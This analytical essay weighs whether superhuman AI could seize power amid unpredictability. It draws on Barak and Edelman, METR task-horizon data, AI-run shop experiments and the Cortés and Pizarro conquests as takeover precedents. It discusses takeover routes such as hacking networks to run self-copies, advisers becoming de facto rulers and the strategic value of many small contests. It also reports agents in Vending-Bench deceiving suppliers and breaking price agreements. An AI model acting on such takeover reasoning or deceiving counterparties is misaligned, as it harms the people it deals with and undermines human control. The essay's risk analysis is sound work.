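An AI might also gain power by managing an organisation better than any person could. Its company would grow at the expense of competitors, and the owners would have good reason to leave more decisions to it. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that superhuman intelligence would help least in this kind of work. They expected AI to surpass people at programming, hacking, marketing and parts of science, but to have little or no advantage as a chief executive or a head of government.

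They separate short-term from long-term goals by whether anyone can judge the result on its own merits. Engineers can test the design of a bridge before anyone builds it, so designing one is a short-term goal, and so is choosing shares to hold for a week. Raising a company's market value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

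1. Systems made up of many interacting people become unpredictable beyond some horizon.
2. Beyond that horizon, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than someone using simple rules of thumb.
3. Chief executives and politicians deal mostly with results near or beyond the horizon, while engineers, doctors and lawyers deal with results inside it.
4. Superhuman intelligence would therefore add a great deal to engineering and little to long-term strategy.
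5. People can use AI systems that have only short-term goals, and so get most of the benefit of superhuman engineering for themselves.
6. An AI pursuing long-term goals of its own would therefore have no insurmountable advantage over people with short-term AI.

Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. They argue that it could take over only if no other kind of AI were powerful, and they deny that this would be the case. The AI would have to defeat future humans who had their own AI tools. Unlike a human playing chess against a computer, a government or company would be allowed to consult another computer.

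They also expected long horizons to make AI harder to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries sequences of actions and receives a reward for good results. Suppose the reward comes only at the end, and each action has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end. The system finishes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it gets almost no rewards to learn from.

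### Where extra skill pays

Barak and Edelman illustrate the argument with a curve, which they call a cartoon because it isn't based on data. As the horizon grows, events become less certain even for the best possible forecaster, and matching that forecaster takes more skill. Once the system becomes unpredictable, the skill required drops back to the level of a simple rule. Tetlock similarly advises forecasters to skip questions that are easy or hopeless and work on those in between.

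The weather behaves roughly like this. To see what this would mean for a company, suppose two firms forecast demand for a product. The weaker forecaster starts with an error of 1 unit and the stronger with 0.1. Both errors double every month, and anyone can get an error of 64 by always forecasting the long-run average.

| Months ahead | Weaker forecaster's error | Stronger forecaster's error | Difference |
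|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 64 | 6.4 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 64 | 25.6 | 38.4 |
| 10 | 64 | 64 | 0 |

The stronger forecaster's advantage is greatest at six months and has disappeared by ten. The claim that skill stops helping at long range is therefore sound for forecasts, but how much this matters to an executive depends on how soon the results of decisions arrive. If most arrive within eight months, the executive would benefit more from better forecasts than someone who plans a week ahead.

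AI Impacts objects that doing as well as possible in a chaotic system doesn't necessarily take less skill, because good rules of thumb can be hard to find and use. A firm that can't forecast demand, for example, still has to decide how much cash to hold and whether to sign a two-year or a ten-year lease. However, each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit in such a system.

The division between short-term and long-term jobs is also too neat. A reader of Barak and Edelman's blog pointed out that scientists pursue very long programmes. The mathematician Richard Hamilton devised a plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew it would succeed, and Grigori Perelman eventually completed it. Many executives think mainly about the next quarter.

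### The Swedish army tests

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite research by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests. The table shows how many standard deviations each occupation's average cognitive score was above the average for all the men tested.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |
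| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | +0.9 | not comparable |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |

The people with the longest horizons score somewhat lower on these tests, although they usually earn more. Barak and Edelman reason that AI's main advantage would be processing a lot of information quickly, which the tests roughly measure in people. If that ability were the key to leadership, they say, leaders should score in the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the average.

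The test could not have shown a gap of three standard deviations even if one existed. The army scores recruits from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so no group can average more than two standard deviations above the mean. Doctors also fall far short of three, and nobody concludes from this that a more intelligent machine would be no better at diagnosis.

The comparison between occupations also supports the argument less than it seems to. Executives of large firms score almost the same as lawyers, judges and political scientists. Among executives, the average score rises with the size of the firm, from 0.4 to 0.85. If planning for more people over longer periods made intelligence less useful, we might expect the average to fall. The average may rise because large firms have more applicants to choose from, but they still seem to choose more intelligent people, or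 people with some other quality that goes with intelligence.

Selection on other traits could produce the whole pattern. Suppose a good executive needs four equally important and unrelated traits, such as intelligence, charm, stamina and nerve, and boards choose people whose total is two standard deviations above average. Those people will average only one standard deviation above the mean on each trait (2 divided by the square root of 4). Their intelligence will look unremarkable, even though an extra unit of it helps as much as an extra unit of any other trait. Readers who replied to Barak and Edelman on LessWrong made this point in general terms, and AI Impacts adds that a trade-off between intelligence and charisma would have the same effect. Medical schools, by contrast, admit students largely on their grades, which correlate closely with test scores.

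Barak and Edelman partly anticipate this. They argue that if smarter executives were better, companies that pay executives so much would presumably have hired them already. But a company can hire only from the people who exist, and few of the most intelligent also have the other traits an executive needs. An AI developer doesn't face that shortage in the same way, since it could try to train one system to have all of these traits.

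The scores also cover only a narrow range of ability. Even if luck and charm matter more than intelligence among people who are all fairly clever, a mind far outside the human range might still have an advantage. The tests measure how well a man of about 18 solves short problems alone, so they can't show what a company would gain from an executive that had read all its contracts and customer complaints. The Swedish data are therefore very weak evidence about AI, in either direction.

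### The executive and the adviser

Barak and Edelman compare two ways a company might use AI. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and justifies its advice by something the board can measure, such as the market share gained by selling a product at a loss, but people still decide. An AI chief executive chooses a whole strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company follows it to the end, much as a chess program gives up its queen because of thousands of variations no human can follow. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies would work in a world less predictable than chess, and they doubt that boards would trust them blindly.

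They are probably right about strategies of that kind, but an AI executive wouldn't have to use one. It could take a step, look at the results and correct its course, as good human executives do. In Millner and Heyen's model, a decision-maker who can change course needs mainly short-range forecasts. A commenter on LessWrong applied the same idea to a takeover, arguing that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would make simple short-term plans in areas where it did have an advantage. For example, it could break into computer networks and run copies of itself there.

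Barak and Edelman had already granted that AI might be superhuman at hacking. They told another commenter, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, that hacking is a well-specified task, so an AI with only short-term goals could do it too, and people could use such systems to find and repair weaknesses first. This is a reasonable answer, but the outcome would depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools and on who has them first, and the unpredictability of long-term strategy affects neither.

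Kosoy also objected that economies and technologies don't settle to a fixed average as the weather does, because resources and inventions can keep accumulating. Barak and Edelman replied that the predictable part of such growth follows a simple trend, which anyone can extrapolate, and that the rest is noise. That works as a reply about forecasting, but an executive tries to change the trend. If an AI-run firm grew 1 percent faster than its competitors each month, its size relative to theirs would increase 3.3-fold over ten years, even if it never planned more than a month ahead.

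An AI chief executive could also benefit from speed, from copying itself and from giving employees more attention. A human executive who works 50 hours a week and has 10,000 employees can spend an average of 18 seconds a week on each of them. An AI could assign a copy of itself to every team, and the copies could share what they learned by that evening. Bostrom counts great speed and great numbers as forms of superintelligence, and neither requires predicting events beyond the horizon.

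A human executive with AI advisers would share some of these gains. But if the advisers make 200 useful recommendations a day and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would take 33 hours a day, so the executive must either approve most of them unread or give up most of the benefit. Barak and Edelman hope that checking an answer will be much easier than finding it, just as undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics that took geniuses to discover. This hope is well founded for a proof or a piece of code, but less so for a strategy, which by their own definition nobody can judge until a company has tried it.

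Chess went through a similar change. As Barak and Edelman note, teams of a human and a program used to beat programs playing alone, but major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped since the program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer contributed anything. In business, trust might keep the human partner useful for longer. One commenter argued that people would trust a firm with a human in charge more than one run entirely by AI, and trust helps a firm get loans, licences and allies.

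Another reader held that an AI needs to find only one brilliant strategy, so sceptics would have to show that none exists. This is true, but the AI also has to recognise the strategy before using it. If it can't tell which plans will work, it has to try them, and its chance of success depends on what happens when a plan fails. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success. If failures were harmless, a hundred attempts would have an 87 percent chance of at least one success. If each failure had a 10 percent chance of getting the AI switched off, its chance of ever succeeding would be at most about 17 percent, however many plans it had ready.

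After joining OpenAI to work on safety, Barak continued to argue, in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), that humanity can survive a superintelligence that doesn't share its values. He and Edelman added a note on LessWrong that the 2022 essay was closer to Barak's views than to Edelman's.

### Longer tasks

When the essay appeared, language models could do little that took a person more than a few minutes. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, has since measured their progress by a "time horizon". According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours at the start of 2026, meaning that it succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months later, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66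 hours. Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March thought that was much too low.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

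The trend is less regular than a constant doubling time suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. It was therefore much easier for AI systems to progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with records of actual work. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths estimated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those AI manages inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those it manages at Google.

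OpenAI published its own figures in *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates for research tasks that agents completed without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If every hour of work carried the same independent risk of ruining the task, doubling the task's length would square the chance of success. The October figure for the longer tasks would then be about 21 percent (0.46 × 0.46), and the March figure about 5 percent. The actual rates are much higher. Agents may notice and repair many of their mistakes, so that wrong steps ruin the task less often than Barak and Edelman feared. Researchers may also delegate only the long tasks that suit AI. They changed what they delegated between March and October,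 which may account for some of the improvement.

None of this directly contradicts Barak and Edelman, because a long task is not the same as a long-term goal. Even if a program takes a week to write, somebody can test it as soon as it is finished. They did underestimate reinforcement learning, which by 2022 had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. It has since driven much of the progress in mathematics and programming, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. But in those fields a computer can check the answer. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, much as Barak and Edelman expected.

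AI systems seem weakest at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. Researchers also criticised the agents' judgment in interviews described by The Rundown AI. They credited people with the ideas they were asked about behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that AI had helped produce important insights for its successor. One had "no confidence" that the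 human advantage in ideas would last.

This weakness is poor evidence that judgment can't get much better than the human level. Where people still do better than AI, the AI's failures can't all come from irreducible uncertainty, because people face the same uncertainty.

### AI-run shops

Running a business comes closer to what Barak and Edelman had in mind. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as possible in a simulated year. The current version includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, as Epoch AI describes. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the average final balances of several models, together with the results of four games in which three of them ran competing machines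 at the same location:

| Model | Alone | In competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | did not compete |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | did not compete |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Current models can keep a simple business going for a simulated year, and some are much better at it than others. The difference of about $4,300 between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 is large compared with the margins of error that Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives for them, $1,074 and $2,094, so skill clearly affects the results. But the designers chose how the simulated customers behave, and the manager of a vending machine can see the effect of a price change within days. Success in the game therefore depends far more on taking many short steps and correcting them than on a ten-year strategy.

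Competition reduced the balances of all three models that took part, probably in part because they shared customers. Rivals could also break agreements. In an earlier contest, described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. The three newer models didn't collude, but all of them deceived suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. In a real market, suppliers who noticed would stop delivering or go to court, so some of these profits might not have lasted.

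In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. IntuitionLabs recounts that the shop lost money at first because of discounts and other mistakes. Anthropic reported that customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and that it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. In a later phase, Anthropic added an AI chief executive, named Seymour Cash, to impose some discipline. Seymour Cash approved about eight times as many requests to go easy on customers as it refused. The shop's finances still improved, and Anthropic gave much of the credit to better tools and to making Claudius follow fixed procedures.

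By August 2025, there were seven AI-run vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Andon Labs also helped set up another machine, which went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded the AI to give away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Within a year of the first experiment, Andon Labs moved on to full-sized shops and cafés, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). In Stockholm, an agent called Mona was given a lease, a budget and full authority over a café. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a glowing account after two weeks, when curiosity alone might have brought in enough customers to fill the café. In September, a visitor to the AI-run store in San Francisco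 found no customers and nothing useful to buy, and the store was losing money fast.

The newest experiment lets AI systems choose the business too. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Andon Labs had three of the strongest public models run five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. Each business had a bank account, a website and a way to take payments, and no human was allowed to help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, mainly because it spent little on advertising, but it made no sales and lost an average of $89, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that a business selling funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, and that one called Santa Picked Up made four and lost $177.

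### Bad luck or bad management?

The agents' failures would support Barak and Edelman's argument only if unpredictable markets caused them. If the agents failed through their own mistakes, more capable agents could do better.

| Business | What went wrong | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Needless discounts, a missed $100 sale | The agent's errors |
| Vending machine tested by reporters | Gave away its stock | The agent's errors |
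| San Francisco store | Stocked little that anyone wanted | Probably the agent's errors |
| Fifteen new businesses | Almost no sales in 77 hours | Unclear |

Customers predictably ask for free goods, and a competent human shopkeeper would have refused. The fifteen new businesses are harder to judge. Perhaps nobody could have known which of them would attract buyers, just as nobody could have picked the winners in Music Lab before it opened. They also had only 77 hours to make a profit, and no human entrepreneurs attempted the same task for comparison. Most of the failures so far are therefore evidence that current agents are gullible and have poor commercial judgment, but weak evidence about what a superintelligent executive could achieve.

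Barak and Edelman suggested a fairer contest, in which a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competes with a firm run entirely by AI. A single pair of firms would prove little, because luck affects a company's results so much. Suppose annual growth among otherwise similar firms has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and an AI executive adds 2 points. Researchers would need about 1,600 firms of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference within a year, by the usual statistical standard. Over ten years they would need about 160 of each, if good and bad years were independent.

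A café chain could run a smaller version sooner by assigning AI managers at random to half of its branches. That would show whether AI is good at stocking shelves, setting prices and arranging shifts, but not whether it is better at deciding what the chain should become in ten years.

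## The conquest of Mexico and Peru: taking power without foresight

An executive who can't see ten years ahead competes with other executives who can't either, and someone who wants to rule a country is in the same position. This suggests a reply to the whole objection from uncertainty. A would-be ruler only has to do better than its rivals, not foresee what a society will do.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this reply. They distinguish "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls", as AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains. Predicting the chess engine Stockfish's moves against a human is a hard call, but predicting that it will win is an easy one, and they think the outcome of a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence is just as easy to call. In their fictional example, an AI called Sable tries several tactics at each stage, and it doesn't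 matter which one works. They think even an AI with the mind of a "moderately genius human" would win, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without rest. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* likewise argues that AI systems with only human ability could win, because they could soon rival civilization in population and resources.

*The Problem*, published by MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares runs, adds that in a world full of surprises, long tasks get done by whoever is best at adapting to obstacles and persisting. On this view, unpredictability may even help the more capable side, because that side recovers faster when plans go wrong.

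Chess is a poor guide to how often the better player wins, because it involves so little luck. History involves much more, and offers some evidence of how much a small advantage matters. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, argues that the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s show how a tiny force with modest advantages can quickly take over a large part of the world. He was responding to the view that an AI would need to be stronger than everyone else combined to take over.

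### Two conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and a few cannons. He knew little more than rumours of a rich empire inland. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés fought the Tlaxcalans, enemies of the Aztecs, and then made them his most important allies. He entered the capital in November and, by his own account, soon took the emperor Moctezuma hostage.

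Over the next year, events repeatedly surprised Cortés. The governor of Cuba, whose orders he had defied, sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him, with a force about twice the size of Cortés's. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated Narváez and recruited the survivors. While he was away, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city revolted. Moctezuma was no longer useful as a hostage because his people had stopped obeying him. He died during the fighting, and the Spaniards lost hundreds of men escaping from the city by night. That autumn a smallpox epidemic, which had probably arrived with Narváez's ships, killed the next emperor.

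Cortés adapted to each of these events. He rebuilt his alliances from Tlaxcala and had 13 small warships made there, which porters carried in pieces to the lake around the capital. In May 1521 he began the final siege with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The city fell in August.

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca highlands in 1532 with 168 men. An epidemic had killed the emperor, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war. The winner, Atahualpa, came to meet Pizarro with several thousand attendants, most unarmed. The Spaniards killed many of them and captured him. They collected a huge ransom, executed him anyway, and took the capital, Cuzco, in 1533 with help from Incas who had opposed Atahualpa. Pizarro then installed a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who rebelled in 1536, wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements and nearly retook Cuzco. Meanwhile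 the conquerors fought one another, and Pizarro's rivals murdered him in 1541. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes such a takeover as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey. The conqueror wins a small fight, gains allies, uses them in the next fight, and becomes the leader whom people expect everyone else to follow. The conqueror does not need to forecast the whole campaign to do this.

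### How a small edge adds up

The gambler's ruin, a standard problem in probability, shows how someone could win a war without being able to predict the battles. Two players start with 10 units each. The loser of each contest gives one unit to the winner, and the game ends when one player has all 20. Suppose one player has a 55 percent chance of winning each contest. Single results can't be usefully predicted, since even a forecaster who knew the exact odds would improve the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, by only 0.0025 over always guessing 50 percent. Yet the favoured player wins the game about 88 percent of the time.

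If p is the chance of winning a contest, k the units a player starts with and N the total, the chance of winning everything is

(1 − r<sup>k</sup>) / (1 − r<sup>N</sup>), where r = (1 − p)/p

| Chance of winning each contest | Start with 1 of 20 | Start with 4 of 20 | Start with 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 51% | 7% | 27% | 60% |
| 55% | 18.5% | 56% | 88% |
| 60% | 33% | 80% | 98% |

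Irreducible uncertainty still matters here because it pushes the odds of each contest towards 50 percent. If luck cut the favoured player's chance of winning each one from 55 to 51 percent, their chance of total victory would fall from 88 to 60 percent.

A player who starts with one unit will probably lose even with an edge, but most of the danger comes early, and the size of the opponent's stake matters little. A player who wins 55 percent of rounds and starts with one unit has an 18 percent chance of never running out, even against an opponent with unlimited units. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk made a similar point about conquest and wealth, suggesting that once an advantage passes some threshold, how much someone gains depends mainly on how much there is to win.

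Several of the model's assumptions often fail in war. The odds in the model are fixed, but in war a winner may gain recruits or frighten its rivals into uniting, and the losers may learn. Manco's troops, for example, learned to trap Spanish horsemen in mountain gorges. The model's players must also continue until one has everything, whereas real rivals can make peace.

Its most important assumption is that the larger player risks only one unit at a time. An empire with 19 units could attack with all of them at once, and the intruder's chance of winning would then be far below 55 percent. Even if each side had 10 units, a single battle for all of them would give the better player only a 55 percent chance of total victory. A side with a small edge should therefore prefer many small contests, and its opponents should try to force a decisive one early. The Aztecs could probably have destroyed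 Cortés on the coast, but they didn't yet know they were in such a contest.

### Allies and epidemics

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall attributes the Spaniards' success mainly to epidemics, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons, and rejects the story that a handful of exceptional men defeated an empire. At the siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés's army may have had 80,000 warriors or more, and only about 1 percent of the army was Spanish. The native cities that supplied the rest had their own reasons for fighting. The Tlaxcalans wanted to bring down an old enemy and saw Cortés as helping them.

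The Spaniards nevertheless ended up ruling their allies as well as their enemies, which is the most worrying part of the precedent. A small group doesn't need to be stronger than everyone else combined if it can lead a coalition and then dominate it.

Matthew Barnett objected in a comment on Kokotajlo's essay that disease explains most of the Spanish success. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and many other leaders before Pizarro arrived, and it ruined the Aztec chain of command before the final siege. Barnett added that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Africans already had some immunity to Old World diseases, and tropical diseases killed Europeans.

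Kokotajlo at first accepted that the lesson might apply only to times of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three history books. His best counterexample is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513 without help from any plague, against enemies who sometimes had more cannons. But Afonso took harbours that ships could supply and defend, not whole empires. The timing in Mexico also partly supports Kokotajlo, since Cortés had made his alliances and entered the capital before the epidemic. But the epidemic came just when the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out and might have destroyed them. It killed many of Cortés's allies too, but few Spaniards, and he gained influence by helping to choose successors for dead allied rulers. The epidemics and the civil war may not have been necessary, but without them both conquests would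 have been much less likely.

### The expeditions that failed

A list of conquerors leaves out people who tried the same thing and died. When someone asked Kokotajlo about them, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Several were at least as strong as the ones that succeeded:

| Expedition | Men | Result |
|---|---|---|
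| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | about 110 | The Maya killed about half, and he died of his wounds |
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519 | about 500 | Took the Aztec capital in 1521 |
| Narváez, Mexico, 1520 | about 1,000 | Lost to Cortés |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | about 300 marched inland | Four reached Mexico eight years later |
| Pizarro, Peru, 1532 | 168 | Took the Inca capital in 1533 |
| De Soto, Florida, 1539 | about 600 | He died in 1542, and about half survived, with no gold and no colony |

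The gambler's ruin model shows why the failures matter. If ten adventurers each start with 1 of the 20 units in a separate game and have an even chance of winning each contest, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of them wins everything. If their chance per contest is 55 percent, this rises to 87 percent. A few great victories are therefore weak evidence of skill unless we also know how many people tried.

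Kokotajlo answers that the successes are too closely grouped to be luck, since conquerors from the same small region took the two largest empires in the Americas within a few decades. This is a good argument that they shared some advantage, but it doesn't show that the advantage was cunning, because they also shared ships, steel, horses and resistance to smallpox.

Hernando de Soto's expedition shows most clearly how much Cortés and Pizarro depended on finding empires in which millions of people already paid tribute to one capital. De Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru and had seen the plan of taking a ruler hostage work there. He later used it himself, with more than three times as many men as Pizarro. But no single ruler governed the country he marched through, so capturing a chief gave him food and porters for a few days before he faced new enemies.

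### Was it an advantage in intelligence?

Nobody has good evidence that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered, and Kokotajlo doesn't claim that they were. He thinks technology was only part of the explanation, because he doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have taken over Mexico. He guesses that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Spaniards had gained from earlier conquests.

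But those warriors would also have lacked Spanish reinforcements and resistance to smallpox, and they would not have been outsiders. A Tlaxcalan might more readily join a stranger against the Aztecs than join a neighbouring city with a long history of feuds. Much of what looks like cunning was routine. Restall shows that Spaniards had been finding interpreters, recruiting native allies and seizing rulers in the Caribbean for years. Atahualpa, as far as anyone knows, had never heard what happened to Moctezuma. If he had, he would presumably have kept his army closer, so the Spaniards' advantage in that meeting was information.

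Our view of the conquistadors' cunning depends heavily on what they wrote about themselves. Gardiner writes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts present the conquest as a just war. Restall argues in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) that Moctezuma stayed in charge for most of the time that Cortés claimed to hold him captive.

Kokotajlo says that his conclusion becomes even stronger if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning. He is right that this would strengthen the claim that a takeover doesn't require vastly superior minds. But it would also weaken any inference from intelligence to power, because an AI, though immune to human diseases, would then need some equivalent of the steel and ships, and intelligence might not supply them.

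### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction in general terms in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that knowledge and tools have made people far more powerful than their ancestors, though human biology has hardly changed. An AI could become very capable without gaining power if its operators limited what it could access. They recommend measures borrowed from engineering and computer security, such as giving a system only the access its task requires, monitoring it and stopping it automatically when it crosses a limit. A related complaint, made in Reason, is that Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence already includes power.

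Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. If they are right, an AI in the gambler's ruin would have no edge in each contest and would start with few or no units. Barak and Edelman rely on a similar idea when they hope that people with short-term AI tools could defeat an AI with long-term goals.

In their online answer to *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say "No" and compare an augmented human to a cyborg horse racing a Model T. That answer covers brain implants and biological enhancement, but not people who give orders to an AI of their own.

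The Tlaxcalans' experience suggests a better reply. They defeated the Aztecs with the help of capable outsiders, who ended up in charge. Kokotajlo imagines something similar with AI, in which people who have AI advisers defeat people who don't, and the advisers gradually become the real rulers. People with powerful helpers stay in control only if the helpers remain loyal or can be dismissed. Unlike the Tlaxcalans with their allies, people can test an AI, restrict its access and turn it off, but each of these becomes harder once an army or an economy depends on it.

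Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for tasks that depend on speed. War is an obvious example, and they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. Their argument is therefore strongest for offices and hospitals, and largely untested for war, the situation most like a conquest.

### Ruling afterwards

The Spanish crown was far better at taking power in Mexico and Peru than at making their societies turn out as it wanted. It wanted a large native population that would work, pay tribute and become Christian, but the population of central Mexico fell by perhaps 80 to 90 percent within a century, mostly because of disease. Winter's *Conquest* recounts that in 1542 the priest Bartolomé de Las Casas described the conquerors' massacres in Mexico and Peru. That year the crown issued laws to limit the colonists' hold over native labour. The colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy,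 and the crown gave up the most important of the limits. American silver poured into Spain and helped push up prices there, yet Philip II defaulted on his debts four times.

Afonso's conquests had a similar aftermath. Portugal wanted the ports so that nobody else could carry spices to Europe, but Afonso failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea. By the middle of the century, large quantities of pepper were again reaching Europe through the Red Sea.

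The Spaniards could still keep control because they demanded less than a planned economy requires. They left much of the local nobility in place and collected tribute through it, as the Aztecs and Incas had done. This took little administration but gave them little influence over how people lived. Size also makes ruling harder. Another reader of Kokotajlo's talk estimated that large premodern empires rarely held more than about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split up within a generation. An AI that could send a copy of itself to every town might not face the same limit, because much of the difficulty came from slow messages and disloyal governors.

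### Making a society simple enough to govern

Rulers can also change a society so that they have less to predict. *Seeing Like a State* (James C. Scott, 1998) describes how states introduced permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers because officials could not tax or conscript people they couldn't identify. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines had officials hand out surnames from a printed list. The viceroy Francisco de Toledo had gone further in Peru in the 1570s. He forced more than a million people out of scattered settlements and into towns laid out on a grid, where officials and priests could count and supervise them, though many later ran away.

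Scott begins with German foresters, who in the 18th and 19th centuries replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which made it easy to calculate how much timber a forest would yield. The first generation of trees did very well, but later ones grew poorly because the foresters had removed the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil fertile. Scott argues that large social plans fail in the same way when they destroy local knowledge and informal arrangements that the planners never noticed, as Soviet planning often did.

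A planner with enough force can remove some of the uncertainty in a society by forbidding whatever is hard to predict, which weakens the objection from uncertainty in one respect. A planner that wants a rich and inventive society can't forbid much, because inventions come from people doing unexpected things, but one that wants only timber or electricity can forbid much more. Even so, the foresters Scott describes wanted only timber, and they still failed in the long run because they didn't understand what timber depended on.

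### Does destruction need less foresight?

Suppose a city depends on ten services that fail independently, such as water, power and food deliveries. A government that keeps each one running 95 percent of the time has all ten running about 60 percent of the time. An attacker with a 20 percent chance of stopping each one has an 89 percent chance of stopping at least one. Destroying a working society takes much less foresight than governing it, because there are many more ways to ruin it than to keep it working.

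Smallpox, which nobody planned, did more damage than any conqueror, but it did not kill everyone. More than 1.5 million people in Mexico still speak Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, and one Maya kingdom stayed independent until 1697 because it was hard to reach. Destroying a civilization takes little foresight, but exterminating a species requires reaching every remote place where its members live or making the whole planet uninhabitable.

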